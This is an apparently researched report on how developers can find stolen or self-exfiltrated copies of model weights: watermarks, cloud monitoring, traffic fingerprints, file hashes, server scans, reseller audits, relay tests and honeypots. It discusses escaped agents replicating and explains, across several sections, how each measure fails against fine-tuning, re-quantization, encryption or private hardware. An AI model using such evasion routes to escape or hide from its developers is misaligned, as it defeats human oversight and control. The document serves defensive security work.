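At detection, the developer runs the suspect's answers through its own unmarked model and keeps only the positions where the top two scores are within τ of each other. It then removes repeated pairs and computes z as before. Neither step uses the key, so an unrelated model's answers should still have 25% green tokens. Hwang and colleagues checked this by rescoring fixed answers with 10,000 random keys, and the spread of the z-scores was within 1% of the theoretical value.

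The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B. The judge gave the unmarked model's French stories a score of 7.51. A z-score above 4 counts as detection here, and an unrelated model would reach that about three times in 100,000.

| | Original mark (δ = 4) | Weaker mark (δ = 2) | Near-tie mark (δ = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's score for French stories | 3.52 | 6.40 | 7.40 |
| Perplexity relative to the unmarked model | 6.09 | 2.16 | 1.04 |
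| z, model unchanged | 102.4 | 31.1 | 31.8 |
| z, weights stored at 4 bits | 104.3 | 33.1 | 33.0 |
| z, half the weights pruned (worse of two methods) | 46.0 | 22.4 | 20.8 |
| z, fine-tuned on French conversations | 10.7 | 8.1 | 10.1 |

The near-tie mark leaves the model's French almost as good as before. In an unchanged copy, its z-score is less than a third of the original mark's, but after fine-tuning on French the two scores are nearly equal. The original mark's damage to the French therefore added very little protection against the fine-tuning, where protection mattered most. Across all four models tested, the largest with 9 billion weights, the near-tie mark's average z-score stayed at or above 9.3 under all of the changes.

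The choice of tokens matters as well as their number. When Hwang and colleagues gave the same boost to randomly chosen green tokens with the same total probability, perplexity rose by 25% instead of 4%. On the two 3-billion-weight models, the near-tie mark lowered perplexity below that of the unmarked model. A mark that favours likely tokens makes text more predictable, which lowers perplexity without necessarily improving the writing. The judge's scores are better evidence of quality, although the judge rated only the language and not whether the answers were correct or imaginative.

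The marks may not survive heavier retraining. The fine-tuning was a single pass through a set of French conversations, and it cut the original mark's z-score by about 90% and the near-tie mark's by two-thirds. It is unclear from these tests how much of either mark would remain after a longer run, or how a model a hundred times larger would behave.

### Writing bits straight into the numbers

A developer can also put a mark in the weights that never shows in the text the model generates. In 2017, researchers first stored a message in the weights of selected layers of a neural network, according to *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025). *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, explains that the developer reads such a mark by repeating the secret procedure that selected the weights and recovering the message from them.

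*LineageMark* (Zhang, Xu and Zhu, 2026) stores each bit as a sum over a group of weights. The secret key determines which weights belong to the group and whether each is added or subtracted. In an unmarked model, the sum is as likely to be positive as negative. The developer nudges the weights until the sum is clearly positive to write a 1, or clearly negative to write a 0.

Suppose a group has 10,000 weights, each typically about 0.02 from zero. Before marking, the signed sum will usually be within about 2 of zero, because most of the weights cancel. If the developer moves every weight by 0.001 in the direction of its secret sign, the sum shifts by 10, five times its natural spread, although each weight moves by only about 5% of its typical size. Rounding the weights to steps of 0.01, a coarse quantization, would typically change the sum by only about 0.3, since the rounding errors also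 cancel. Fine-tuning does more harm if it pushes many of the weights in a group against their secret signs, but nothing makes its changes follow that pattern.

Zhang and colleagues choose weights that matter to the model's function and are less likely to drift, and leave a safety margin in each sum. They report that the marks stayed readable through successive rounds of full fine-tuning, in which every weight can change, and after quantization and pruning. The developer can read the mark with only its key and doesn't need the original model.

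A 64-bit watermark is strong evidence if the bits match, because an unrelated model would match at least 56 of them by chance only about three times in 10 billion. The developer has to deposit both the message and the key beforehand, because otherwise anyone could read 64 bits out of a rival's model and claim them as a watermark.

Reading the mark requires access to the weights, because it consists of small changes to thousands of individual weights that have no systematic effect on the model's answers. The method can't identify a copy that is reachable only through an endpoint. Whoever reads the mark must also know which weights in the suspect model correspond to the marked ones. A model can give identical answers with its internal units reordered or rescaled, and *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* lists both among the changes that existing schemes handle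 poorly. A developer that still has its original model can often realign the suspect with it before reading the mark.

Other schemes store the mark in what the weights compute. In *SEAL* (2025), the developer runs chosen inputs through the suspect model and looks at the hidden states, the lists of numbers that pass between layers. Each secret bit corresponds to whether a hidden state points in the same direction as a secret vector. After changes that include fine-tuning, quantization and merging, the reported error rate averages 0.95% of bits, or less than one wrong bit in a 64-bit mark. Another version, which doesn't require access to the weights, tracks small shifts in the model's preference for certain tokens and has an average error rate of 1.21%. The most damaging single change may have caused more errors than these averages show. *Yet Another Watermark for Large Language Models* (Bao,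 Shi and colleagues, 2025) also writes a mark by altering the weights but recovers it from the generated text alone.

### A different mark for each copy, and the unmarked original

Like planted pairs, weight watermarks can differ from copy to copy, so the developer can tell whose copy leaked. *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Liu, Shin and Wang, 2026) does this for mixture-of-experts models, the design behind many current large models. Such a model contains many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them.

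The developer gives each licensee a codeword of 16 symbols, each with four possible values, which allows about 4.3 billion codewords. It trains 64 small weight updates once, one for each value at each position. It then builds each licensee's copy by adding the 16 updates that match its codeword, without further training. Each position also has a secret trigger. When a prompt contains that trigger, the update for that position steers the router towards a particular expert.

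If the developer has the suspect model's weights, it can send the triggers and watch which experts the router chooses. It can also subtract the original model's weights from the suspect's and estimate how much of each stored update the difference contains. In an intact copy, the estimate is close to 1 for the 16 updates that the developer added and close to 0 for the other 48. If the developer can only query the suspect, it builds candidate versions of the model and finds the one that best predicts the suspect's answers. Liu, Shin and Wang report up to 100% accuracy with weight access, and at least 98.8% without it, on five models of up to about 30 billion weights. They assume that the thief has limited computing power, which fits a careless licensee better than a state.

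Neither a text watermark nor a set of bits proves who trained the model. LineageMark deliberately lets later contributors add marks beside the earlier ones, and a thief could do the same to a stolen copy and then claim to own it. The developer can respond by producing an earlier version that has the developer's mark but not the thief's. The thief can't produce a version without the developer's mark unless they also stole an unmarked one.

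Stolen or escaped weights may well be the unmarked original. Near-tie detection and the subtraction method both require the developer to have that original, and Liu, Shin and Wang assume that nobody outside the developer ever obtains it. That is reasonable for a company worried about its licensees, but an intruder on the company's servers, or an agent copying itself out, would take whichever version is there. The developer should therefore run the marked version internally too, and keep the original offline. A mark that the developer can read with the key alone, as in LineageMark, avoids the problem because the developer can mark the master copy and delete the unmarked one.

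## Searching cloud compute for a running copy

Watermarks and planted answers help only once the developer has a suspect model to test. One way to find one is to look for the machines running it. A thief or an escaped agent without suitable hardware has to rent servers from a compute provider such as Amazon Web Services or CoreWeave. The developer can't see into those servers, so it has to ask the providers to look, or get a court or government to ask them.

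### How much hardware a copy needs

The memory a model needs is roughly its number of weights times the bytes per weight. One trillion weights take 2 TB at 16 bits (two bytes) each and 0.5 TB at 4 bits. To answer at a useful speed, the model has to fit in the memory of graphics processors (GPUs), which providers usually rent out in servers of eight. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) lists the memory of common GPUs, and the table uses its figures to show what the weights alone would need.

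| GPU | Memory of eight | One trillion weights at 16 bits | One trillion weights at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (80 GB) | 640 GB | 25 GPUs, four servers | 7 GPUs, one server |
| H200 (141 GB) | 1,128 GB | 15 GPUs, two servers | 4 GPUs, one server |
| B200 (192 GB) | 1,536 GB | 11 GPUs, two servers | 3 GPUs, one server |

The model also needs working memory, mostly to store data about each token it has processed. If each of 100 layers stores two lists of 1,024 numbers per token, at two bytes a number, the model needs about 0.4 MB per token, or 41 GB for a conversation of 100,000 tokens. One agent with a conversation that long would fit beside the 4-bit weights on an H100 server. Ten such agents would need about 0.9 TB including the weights, which would take an H200 server or a second H100 server.

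A stolen trillion-weight model can therefore run on one or two rented servers, an order too common to draw any provider's attention. A model ten times as large would take four B200 servers at 4 bits per weight. The 4-bit trillion-weight copy would also fit on sixteen gaming cards with 32 GB each, or in the ordinary memory of a large server without GPUs, where it would run much more slowly.

Most existing proposals to monitor compute aim at training, so they are poorly suited to finding a running copy. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Governing Through the Cloud* that compute providers help governments enforce AI rules. They suggested that providers concentrate on the very largest jobs, such as training runs on tens of thousands of processors, and ignore the vast majority of others. This filter would miss a stolen copy unless its operator ran it on an enormous scale and rented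 most of the servers from one provider.

### What the provider can see

Cloud providers already collect a lot of data about their customers for billing, maintenance and fraud prevention. The table draws on Heim and colleagues' account of these records and shows how much each kind would help find a running copy.

| What the provider sees | Is a large model running? | Which model is it? |
|---|---|---|
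| Identity and payment | No | No |
| Hardware rented, and for how long | It shows whether one could run | No, but it limits the size |
| Network traffic | Sometimes, if answers stream out of the server | Only from a short list of known models, in laboratory tests |
| Power and performance counters | Usually | At best the type of model, and at great cost |
| Stored files, where the provider can read them | Yes | Yes, if the file is unchanged |

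Account and traffic records are most useful when the developer already has a lead. Suppose its logs show that 500 GB went to an unfamiliar internet address. The provider that owns the address can look up which customer was using it, how they paid and whether they also rented a server with enough memory to run the model. At one gigabit per second the transfer would take 67 minutes, so it should stand out in any record of which machines exchanged data and how much. Without a lead, the provider has to check all its customers.

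### Recognising a running model from power and counters

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed as an open question whether anyone could reliably classify computing jobs as training, inference (running a trained model) or work unrelated to AI. Two studies from 2026 largely answer that question under laboratory conditions.

Rahman and Tajdari classified GPU jobs using nine readings, including power draw, temperature and memory in use, which can be taken from NVIDIA GPUs once a second without slowing the job. They recorded about 1,400 runs on nine kinds of GPU, with models as large as DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights. Their classifier distinguished training from other jobs with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the other jobs as training. But a stolen model that only answers prompts isn't training, so the classifier correctly groups it with video rendering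 and cryptocurrency mining.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) distinguished all three kinds of work. They clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single H200 GPU and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 open-weight models and 25 other workloads. The classifier was right 97% of the time, even on models that were not in its training data. The models had 4 to 21 billion weights and ran alone on one GPU, so the result may not hold for a much larger model spread across eight GPUs and serving many users at once.

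They used a probe because the GPU's own readings pass through software, so whoever controls the machine can falsify them. This is a serious problem when the owner of the machines is the suspect, but it matters less when an honest provider is checking a customer, because the provider can often read the hardware from outside the customer's part of the system.

Even a perfect test for inference would not single out the copy, because a provider with 50,000 customers lawfully running models would get 50,000 other correct detections. The signals would also have to show which model is running, and results on this are limited. Rahman and Tajdari cite a system called WAVE that distinguishes types of inference job with 87% to 93% accuracy, but reading the detailed counters it needs makes a job take 13 to 54 times as long. No provider could slow paying customers' jobs that much. Memory readings give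 a rough idea of a model's size, although serving software often reserves most of a GPU's memory regardless of what the model needs.

If the thief fine-tunes the copy, that job will register as training, as will every customer's fine-tuning of an open-weight model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also warns that training and inference may become harder to tell apart as their computations become more similar.

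Power readings for a whole data centre are no use for finding a running copy of a model. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) looks for one dominant training run in the power that a data centre draws through a single meter, and treats the same data centre running inference as the negative case. An eight-GPU server running a copy would draw about 10 kilowatts, or 0.01% of the load of a 100-megawatt site.

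### Recognising a model from its encrypted traffic

Most services stream an answer while the model is still generating it. Encryption hides the words, but anyone on the network path, including the cloud provider, can record the size and timing of each packet, which depend partly on the model.

In *LLMs Have Rhythm*, Alhazbi, Hussain and colleagues (2025) measured the time between tokens for 16 models of 1 to 9 billion weights on one gaming GPU. Gemma 2, with 9 billion weights, took an average of 9.9 milliseconds per token, while a 2-billion-weight Gemma took 3.1. Models of similar size also differed in how regular their timing was. They then trained a neural network to recognise models, including ten commercial ones accessed through their websites, from half-second stretches of traffic. They report that the network stayed accurate on another day, on another internet connection and through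 a VPN.

A larger test shows how much the results depend on the conditions. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, sent each of 60 prompts 100 times to each of ten open-weight models, producing 60,000 encrypted conversations. The models had roughly 3 to 15 billion weights and all ran on the same server. A classifier using 168 measurements of each conversation identified the model 97.7% of the time, averaged across the ten models. In a separate comparison, accuracy fell from 98.5% with five candidate models to 92.2% with 20.

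Ordinary variation reduced accuracy more than lengthening the list of models did. Rewording the prompts cut it from 93.2% to 69.5%, and changing the sampling temperature cut it to between 75% and 89%.

The classifier also had to choose a model from its list, because it could not answer "none of these". In a search, nearly every service is running something else. If a provider used such a classifier, with a list of 20 models that included the stolen one, on traffic from 10,000 services running none of them, it would label about 500 services as running the stolen model, assuming the wrong answers fell evenly across the list.

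A stolen copy may not produce the traffic fingerprint that the developer knows. Bursts, which are unbroken runs of packets in one direction, were the most informative measurement in Pouryousef and colleagues' tests. They gave 94.2% accuracy on their own, compared with 66.5% for timing alone. But the pattern of bursts depends on the software that splits the answer into messages as well as on the model, and a thief will probably use different serving software from the developer's. An earlier study, *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* (2024), found that a packet from a commercial service doesn't always hold exactly one token, so packet times don't show exactly when the model generated each token.

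Fine-tuning may change the fingerprint too. Two of the ten models shared the same 14-billion-weight base, and one of them had further training in scientific reasoning. The classifier recognised 100% of the base model's conversations and 96.7% of the other's. It could tell the two apart, which suggests that a fine-tuned copy may no longer resemble the original.

The developer could prepare better references by recording its own model's traffic on the common kinds of GPU, with the popular serving programs and at each likely precision. Five GPUs, four programs and three precisions would require 60 sets of recordings, not counting fine-tuned versions. Nobody appears to have tested this on a frontier model. Comparing traffic also fails if the model's answers never leave the machine. An escaped agent could run its model and tools on one server, and the provider would then see only the agent's visits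 to websites and other services.

So a traffic match is a reason to look more closely at a server, and much too weak to justify switching it off.

### Matching stored files

Matching files is the only way to identify a model almost with certainty. The developer runs each of its weight files through a hash function such as SHA-256 and sends the hashes to cloud providers, which compare them with hashes of the files in their storage. Two different files practically never share a hash, so most false alarms would come from authorized copies held by the developer's partners, whose accounts the developer can list in advance. The hashes reveal nothing useful about the weights, so the developer can share them widely.

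Searching cloud compute for known files has a precedent. Heim and colleagues point out that laws against child sexual abuse material already require compute providers to detect and report it, and matching against lists of known images is a standard way to do so. Image matching often uses hashes that still match after small changes, such as resizing. With SHA-256, changing one weight in a trillion is enough to hide the file from the search.

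A search by exact hash therefore finds only unmodified files, and routine engineering modifies nearly all files. Quantization, full fine-tuning and merging rewrite almost every number in the model. Even converting the model to another file format, or splitting it into pieces of a different size, changes every file's hash while leaving the model's behaviour exactly the same. Renaming a file doesn't change its hash, and neither does a common form of fine-tuning that saves its changes in a small separate file and leaves the original files intact.

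Hashing smaller units would help a little. A weight file consists of many blocks of numbers, called tensors. A provider that hashed each tensor separately could still recognise a copy that someone had only repackaged, or one whose fine-tuning had left some layers unchanged. To recognise a quantized copy, the provider would have to compare the numbers themselves, which means opening a customer's files and having something from the developer to compare them with.

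Cloud providers typically cannot inspect a customer's code or data, by design, according to Heim and colleagues. Hash matching also fails if the customer encrypts stored files with a private key, as many careful businesses do. It takes little enough effort to be worth doing in the first hours after a theft, when the files may still be in their original form, but finding no match is not evidence that the copy is elsewhere.

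### Knowing the customer

Under several proposals, compute providers would have to find out who their customers are, as banks already do. These checks would make it harder to rent servers under a false name and could connect a suspicious server to a person or company, but they wouldn't show what the server is running.

Providers already hold names, payment details, internet addresses and sometimes identity documents, but Heim and colleagues warn that customers can falsify much of this. For the largest customers, they suggest stricter checks modelled on those that banks make on risky clients, which can include finding out who ultimately owns a company. They also suggest that these customers declare what they intend to run, so that the provider can compare this with what it measures. Requiring declarations from everyone who rents even a single eight-GPU server would cover stolen copies, but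 it would cost far more, and a thief could claim to be running an open-weight model of about the same size.

In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 called for rules requiring cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. The Commerce Department proposed such rules in early 2024 but had not finalized them when President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. The proposal rested partly on an older order against malicious hacking, so it kept some of its legal basis. However, providers don't have to follow a proposed rule, and it is unclear whether this one will ever take effect. For now, American providers check identities mainly to get paid, prevent fraud and comply with sanctions.

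The rules would have done little against a stolen model in any case. The identity check covered only foreign customers and the reporting duty covered only training, so neither would have applied to an American who rented one server to run a copy. A foreign intelligence agency could have passed the identity check by using a front company with real documents. Identity checks would probably hinder an escaped agent most, because it has no legal identity and would need to use somebody else's.

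### Whether providers should look

Cloud providers are better placed than any other outsider to act on a running copy, which is the first argument for monitoring. Once a provider knows where the copy is, it can cut off the account immediately and preserve the disk as evidence, which would give investigators the suspect's weights.

The alternatives to a search are also bad. In a paper for RAND, Vermeer considers three ways the United States might act alone and at short notice against a rogue AI that had spread around the world: electromagnetic pulses from high-altitude explosions, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI tools sent to fight it. Vermeer deliberately leaves out more local measures. Asking providers to search their servers is far less disruptive than the first two options, and it works best early, while there are few copies to find.

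METR, which examined part of OpenAI's July 2026 incident, is less hopeful about stopping copies once they have spread. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of its work on "rogue replication", METR found no decisive barrier to agents acquiring resources and multiplying outside human control, and thought that agents could become impractical to shut down completely if they ran on hidden clusters of machines. The hardware estimates support the concern about shutdown, since a copy that needs only one server can run in a great many places.

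Privacy is the most immediate objection. Hospitals, law firms and rival AI companies rent servers on the understanding that the provider won't read their data. Counting GPUs or logging power use intrudes very little, but it can't identify a model. That requires examining files, and legal authority that a government grants for finding stolen weights could later be used to search for something else. A sensible compromise would let providers compare hashes automatically but require a warrant or a specific lead before anyone opens a file.

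Heim and colleagues thought even a 5% error rate might be too high if each mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

Confidential computing would further limit what the provider can see. The processor encrypts the data it is working on, so even the provider's staff can't read it. Customers have good reasons to want this, and AI developers want it too because it protects weights from theft in the cloud. The provider would still see the hardware rented, the power it draws and the volume of traffic, but could not inspect the model. Heim and colleagues hope that the same technology might one day let customers prove certain facts about a job without revealing the rest. A customer could then show that its model was on an approved list, but this would catch thieves only if providers refused every customer who declined to take part.

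Coverage is a harder problem, because a search can only find copies running on providers that take part. The largest American companies could agree on a procedure with the main developers, but small providers may lack the staff, and foreign ones may have no duty to help or may answer to the government that stole the model. Heim and colleagues accept that their scheme depends on many countries adopting it, since customers could otherwise move to countries with weaker rules.

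A company or state with its own GPUs can run a copy without a cloud provider or any other outsider seeing the account, the files or the power readings. Probes like Gargiulo and Kulp's would require physical access to the machines and probably inspectors permanently on site. A government might accept this under a treaty, but a thief would not. Without such access, the developer has a chance of detecting the copy only if it does something in public, such as answering strangers' prompts through an endpoint.

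## Searching API marketplaces, model hubs and the open internet

A developer can look for a copy that serves the public without a cloud provider's help, because whoever runs the copy has to make it reachable. The search is meant to produce a list of suspected copies to test. How much the developer can learn about each one depends on where it appears.

| Where to look | What the developer finds | Usual access | Who might put a copy there |
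|---|---|---|---|
| Model hubs | Weight files | Weights | A leaker, or people who modified the leak |
| Exposed model servers | Addresses that answer anyone | Text, sometimes probabilities | Someone careless |
| Resellers and routing services | Endpoints for sale | Text, sometimes probabilities | A criminal seller |
| Decoy servers | Attacks by AI agents | Whatever text the agent writes | A hacker, or an escaped agent |

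### Model hubs, and the miqu-1-70b leak

Model hubs are the easiest place to search, since the developer can download any suspicious model and compare it with the original. The developer can rule out most uploads without downloading the weights, because a model's configuration file, which is only a few kilobytes, gives the number of layers, their width and the size of the vocabulary.

The best-known case on a model hub began around January 28, 2024, when a user named "Miqu Dev" uploaded a model called miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face. The same day, someone posted a link to it on the message board 4chan. According to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*, users noticed that the upload specified the same prompt format as models from Mistral, a French AI company, and that it scored close to GPT-4, then the leading model, on the EQ-Bench test. One researcher wondered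 whether "miqu" stood for "Mistral quantized".

These clues were weak evidence, because anyone can adopt Mistral's prompt format and any good model can get a high score. Some users thought Mistral had deliberately leaked the model for publicity, while others suspected a rogue employee or customer.

Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, identified the model within days, writing on X that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked a quantized and watermarked version of an old model, which Mistral had trained from Meta's Llama 2. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* gives the same account. The public identification therefore relies on Mistral's statement, not on any published test.

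Quantization made the model practical for more people to run, and the model evidently remained capable enough for users to notice it. A search for hashes of the full-precision files would have missed the quantized version, though Mistral could still have found a hash match if the customer had received the files already quantized.

The watermark's role is less clear. Neither account explains how Mistral traced the leak, so the case isn't evidence that watermarks work. Mensch did know that the leak came from a customer's employee, which is what a mark specific to each customer is designed to reveal.

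Modified versions soon followed. Users converted the weights back to a higher-precision format, which makes them easier to train but doesn't restore what the rounding removed. Hugging Face's *Senku 70B Full GGUF* describes a model fine-tuned from such a conversion and merged with the leaked weights. Hugging Face's *miqu 1 103b GGUF* describes a 120-layer model made by repeating and interleaving miqu's 80 layers. A search for 80-layer uploads would miss it. Both pages name miqu as the source, which makes these models easy to find, but someone hiding a theft would have no reason to do the same.

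Mensch commented on the upload that its poster "might consider attribution", and the files were still available when VentureBeat published its article.

### Exposed model servers

Many people run open-weight models with Ollama, a free program that downloads and serves them. By default it accepts requests only from the same machine, but common setups expose it to the whole internet without a password. Anyone can then get a list of the server's models by contacting it on its usual port, 11434.

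Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ollama in the Wild*, scanned every IPv4 address (the older and still common kind of internet address) for these servers each day for a year. SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, ran a similar search with the scanning company Censys and reported it in *Silent Brothers*. Hou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, instead searched an existing index of internet services for 15 programs that people use with AI models.

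| Study | Period | Total | What the total counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | April 20, 2025 | 320,102 | Services of 15 programs, including 155,423 for Ollama |
| SentinelLABS | 293 days | 175,108 | Ollama hosts seen at least once |
| Xu and colleagues | February 2025 to February 2026 | 152,137 | Ollama addresses seen at least once |

These totals greatly overstate how many servers a developer would have to check on a given day. Xu and colleagues found 16,059 live Ollama addresses on their last day. Their daily count peaked at 16,821 on April 25, 2025, five days after Hou and colleagues found more than nine times as many in the index. The index probably still listed many servers that had gone offline, though differences in method may also explain some of the gap. The total of 320,102 also includes programming notebooks and chat interfaces, many of which may hold no model themselves.

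The servers change quickly, so developers need to search often. On an average day, Xu and colleagues saw 775 new addresses and lost 761 old ones. About a quarter of the addresses (26.4%) appeared on only one day, and half appeared on five days or fewer. A developer that scanned once a month would miss most of the short-lived ones. Some of this turnover may come from servers that changed address, so a developer could also test the same server repeatedly.

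Model names are a poor guide to which servers to test, because an operator can call a model anything and the servers in Xu and colleagues' scans reported 26,087 different names. Size is more useful, at least for finding a frontier model. The most common model in those scans was only 271 MB, and SentinelLABS found that models with 8 to 14 billion weights were the most prevalent. A trillion-weight model would stand out, even at 4 bits per weight, if the server reported its size accurately.

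A stolen frontier model probably won't be on an open Ollama server. Whoever ran it would have good reason to require a password and, because the model is so large, would more likely use software designed for heavy traffic, such as vLLM. Hou and colleagues found 6,077 exposed vLLM services. Xu and colleagues covered only Ollama's usual port and warn against applying their results to other serving programs.

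If a scan finds a suspect, the developer may not learn who runs it. SentinelLABS could not classify the networks of 16% to 19% of its hosts, depending on the method. The address may still lead to a company that can help, because ten cloud and hosting providers accounted for 47% of Xu and colleagues' observations, although that figure gives more weight to long-lived addresses. Xu and colleagues requested only the list of models and the software version. Sending test prompts uses a stranger's hardware without permission, so the developer should take legal advice before doing it on a large scale.

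### Resellers, and what an audit of them tested

Resellers offer access to well-known models to people who can't buy it officially or want to pay less. Many use undocumented suppliers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls these services "shadow APIs", and its method of finding them would also work for a developer looking for stolen weights.

Zhang and colleagues started with papers accepted at the 2024 ICLR and ACL conferences. Among the 2,113 papers with public code, they found 92 projects that used language models through an API, 21 of which sent requests to at least one shadow API. They identified these by looking for code that kept an official model's name but replaced the official web address with another. They then searched GitHub for those addresses, collected any new addresses from the projects they found, and repeated the search until nothing new appeared.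 They found 17 services in the code of 187 papers. The method can't find services that appear only in private code or that sell mainly to customers other than researchers.

The sellers were hard to trace. Fifteen of the 17 services belonged to individuals whose identities were not transparent, and four had closed by the time Zhang and colleagues finished the paper. Eleven ran on open-source software for combining and reselling access to several models. One service drew on more than 54 suppliers, some labelled as being of undisclosed origin.

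The audit tested eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on three of the services, for a total of 24 endpoints. A fingerprinting program called LLMmap sent each endpoint a set of prompts and looked for the closest match among 60 known models. Eleven endpoints (45.83%) matched a different model from the one they advertised. Another three (12.50%) matched the right model, but their answers differed markedly from those of the official service.

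Fingerprinting errors are unlikely to explain all 11 failures. Zhang and colleagues also ran LLMmap on six endpoints of their own, three honest and three with a substituted model. It wrongly flagged the honest ones in 3% of tests and missed the substitutes in 5%. At a 3% false-positive rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce fewer than one false failure on average, although the check covered only a few models under controlled conditions.

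Zhang and colleagues treat a failed endpoint's match with another model as evidence of substitution, but not as proof of which model is running or that the seller meant to deceive anyone. They don't extend the results to the other 14 services. They also caution that a service can change its suppliers at any time, so an endpoint that passed during the study, from September to December 2025, may later serve a different model. Black-box tests couldn't establish whether a substitute was a distilled, fine-tuned or quantized version of another model.

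The audit tests whether an endpoint serves the model it names, while a developer looking for stolen weights has to check whether any endpoint, under any name, serves its own model. The same result can therefore have opposite meanings, as these OpenAI examples from the audit show.

| Sold as | Closest match | Audit result | For OpenAI's theft search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | Pass | Suspect, though probably a relay |
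| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Fail | Suspect, though probably a relay |
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model | Fail | Low priority |

Nine of the 24 endpoints claimed to serve an OpenAI model. Six of those nine matched some OpenAI model, including two that failed the audit, and OpenAI would want to test all six. None of the 15 endpoints sold under a Google or DeepSeek name matched an OpenAI model, but a search for stolen weights should include them because a thief may not advertise the model's real name.

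For the same reason, the search should go beyond the services in the audit. Zhang and colleagues excluded routing services such as OpenRouter, which offer many companies' models through one interface, because these services disclose where they send requests. The developer can use that disclosure to check each host against its list of authorised partners and test unfamiliar models from unfamiliar hosts. A large search will produce more false matches, so a match at this stage only puts an endpoint on the list for further testing.

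A low price doesn't show that a service is running copied weights either. A thief with the weights can undercut the official service because they pay only for hardware, but so can a reseller that secretly substitutes a cheaper model or uses stolen accounts. One service in the audit sold "GPT-5" for 71% of the official price, but its answers most closely matched those of GLM-4-9B.

### Telling a relay from a copy

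Most endpoints that match the developer's model are probably just relaying requests to the developer's official API, so the next step is to send each endpoint a unique string and search the official API's logs for it.

The string should look like part of an ordinary question, such as one about the opening hours of an invented "Tessaly Vorn Museum" on "Quillbrack Street". The developer uses new names for each prompt and records the time and endpoint. If the prompt asks the model to repeat the names in its answer, the developer can also see that they reached whatever model replied.

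The log search has to include the developer's cloud partners. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reports Anthropic's claim that resellers use networks of fraudulent accounts to spread traffic across its own API and third-party clouds. A relay that buys access through a cloud company may leave no trace in the developer's own logs. Partners can protect their customers' privacy by searching for the strings themselves and reporting only the matches.

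If the string appears in the official logs, the suspect forwarded that prompt. If the logged answer also matches the one the suspect returned, the answer almost certainly came from the official service. The developer can then close the account responsible.

A reseller can send different requests to different suppliers, so finding one test string in the developer's logs doesn't show that the whole endpoint uses the official model. Suppose a service forwards 90% of its requests to the official model and answers the other 10% from a stolen copy. If the developer sends ten strings, there is a 35% chance that all ten will appear in the logs and the copy will be missed. The developer would need to send 44 strings for a 99% chance that at least one reaches the copy.

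A missing string is harder to interpret. It shows only that the search didn't find that text in the logs it covered. The suspect may be running a copy, but there are several innocent explanations:

- It may be running another model, such as a distilled student, that happens to resemble the developer's.
- It may have rewritten or shortened the prompt before forwarding it.
- The request may have gone through a partner that doesn't keep prompts or didn't search its logs.

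The developer can test some of these explanations by sending similar strings through its own test accounts at every partner. If the search finds all 100 of these control strings but none of the 50 sent to the suspect, missing logs are a less likely explanation. The suspect could still be altering the prompts or running a different model. Missing strings therefore strengthen the case for a copy only if the suspect's answers also closely match those of the developer's model, and even then they don't prove it.

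The test is more informative for a model the developer has never released, like the research model in OpenAI's July 2026 incident. No reseller should have access to such a model, so a convincing match would be alarming whatever the logs contained. Finding the test string in the internal logs would suggest that someone was using stolen credentials to reach the original, while not finding it would make a copy more likely.

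### Decoys for AI-driven attacks

A copy used for hacking may attack strangers' servers even if it never answers their prompts. Security researchers study attackers with honeypots, which are decoy systems that look valuable or easy to break into. A developer can use honeypots to find agents that might be running on its model.

*LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) describes an early attempt to detect AI agents among internet attackers. Reworr and Volkov put decoy servers on ten internet addresses and hid instructions in the text that visitors would see. Ordinary attack software would ignore an instruction to enter an unusual command, but a language model might follow it. They also measured response times to separate agents from people. Over about three months, they recorded 8,130,731 attempts and found eight potential AI agents, or about one in a million. At least one of the eight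 often took more than ten seconds between commands and was probably a person. These figures are old, and the decoys saw only a small part of the internet's attack traffic.

The security company Symantec later set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* reports that the decoy received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses. One group of attackers sent it their agent's entire prompt, with about 74 tools for tasks such as finding targets and stealing databases, expecting a real model to carry out the attack. This is good evidence that criminals use other people's models without permission, but it has little bearing on stolen weights, because someone already running a capable model would have less need to look for another.

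A developer needs decoys that can suggest which model is behind an attack. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) describes decoy services that require an agent to write something before it gets what it wants. For example, a decoy might ask for a written explanation of a software change before handing over fake credentials. Some of the decoys also ask the agent to name its model. Using two such decoys, the researchers identified the right model out of 15 candidates 90% to 92% of the time. When they told agents to give a false name, the stated names became unreliable, but the agents' writing still helped to identify the model.

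These results come from experiments with known models, not real attacks. Like the traffic classifiers, the classifier for the agents' writing has no "none of these" option. The developer would have to add its own models to the list, including unreleased ones, and test how the system handles models that are not on it.

Even when the developer correctly identifies the model behind an agent, the agent could be using either a copy of the weights or the official service. To tell which, the developer can apply the relay test by placing a unique string in a file on the decoy. When an agent reads the file, the string normally becomes part of its next prompt. If the string appears in the official logs, the agent is using the official service. If it doesn't, the developer should first check that the agent read the file, for instance by requiring it to repeat the string in a form.

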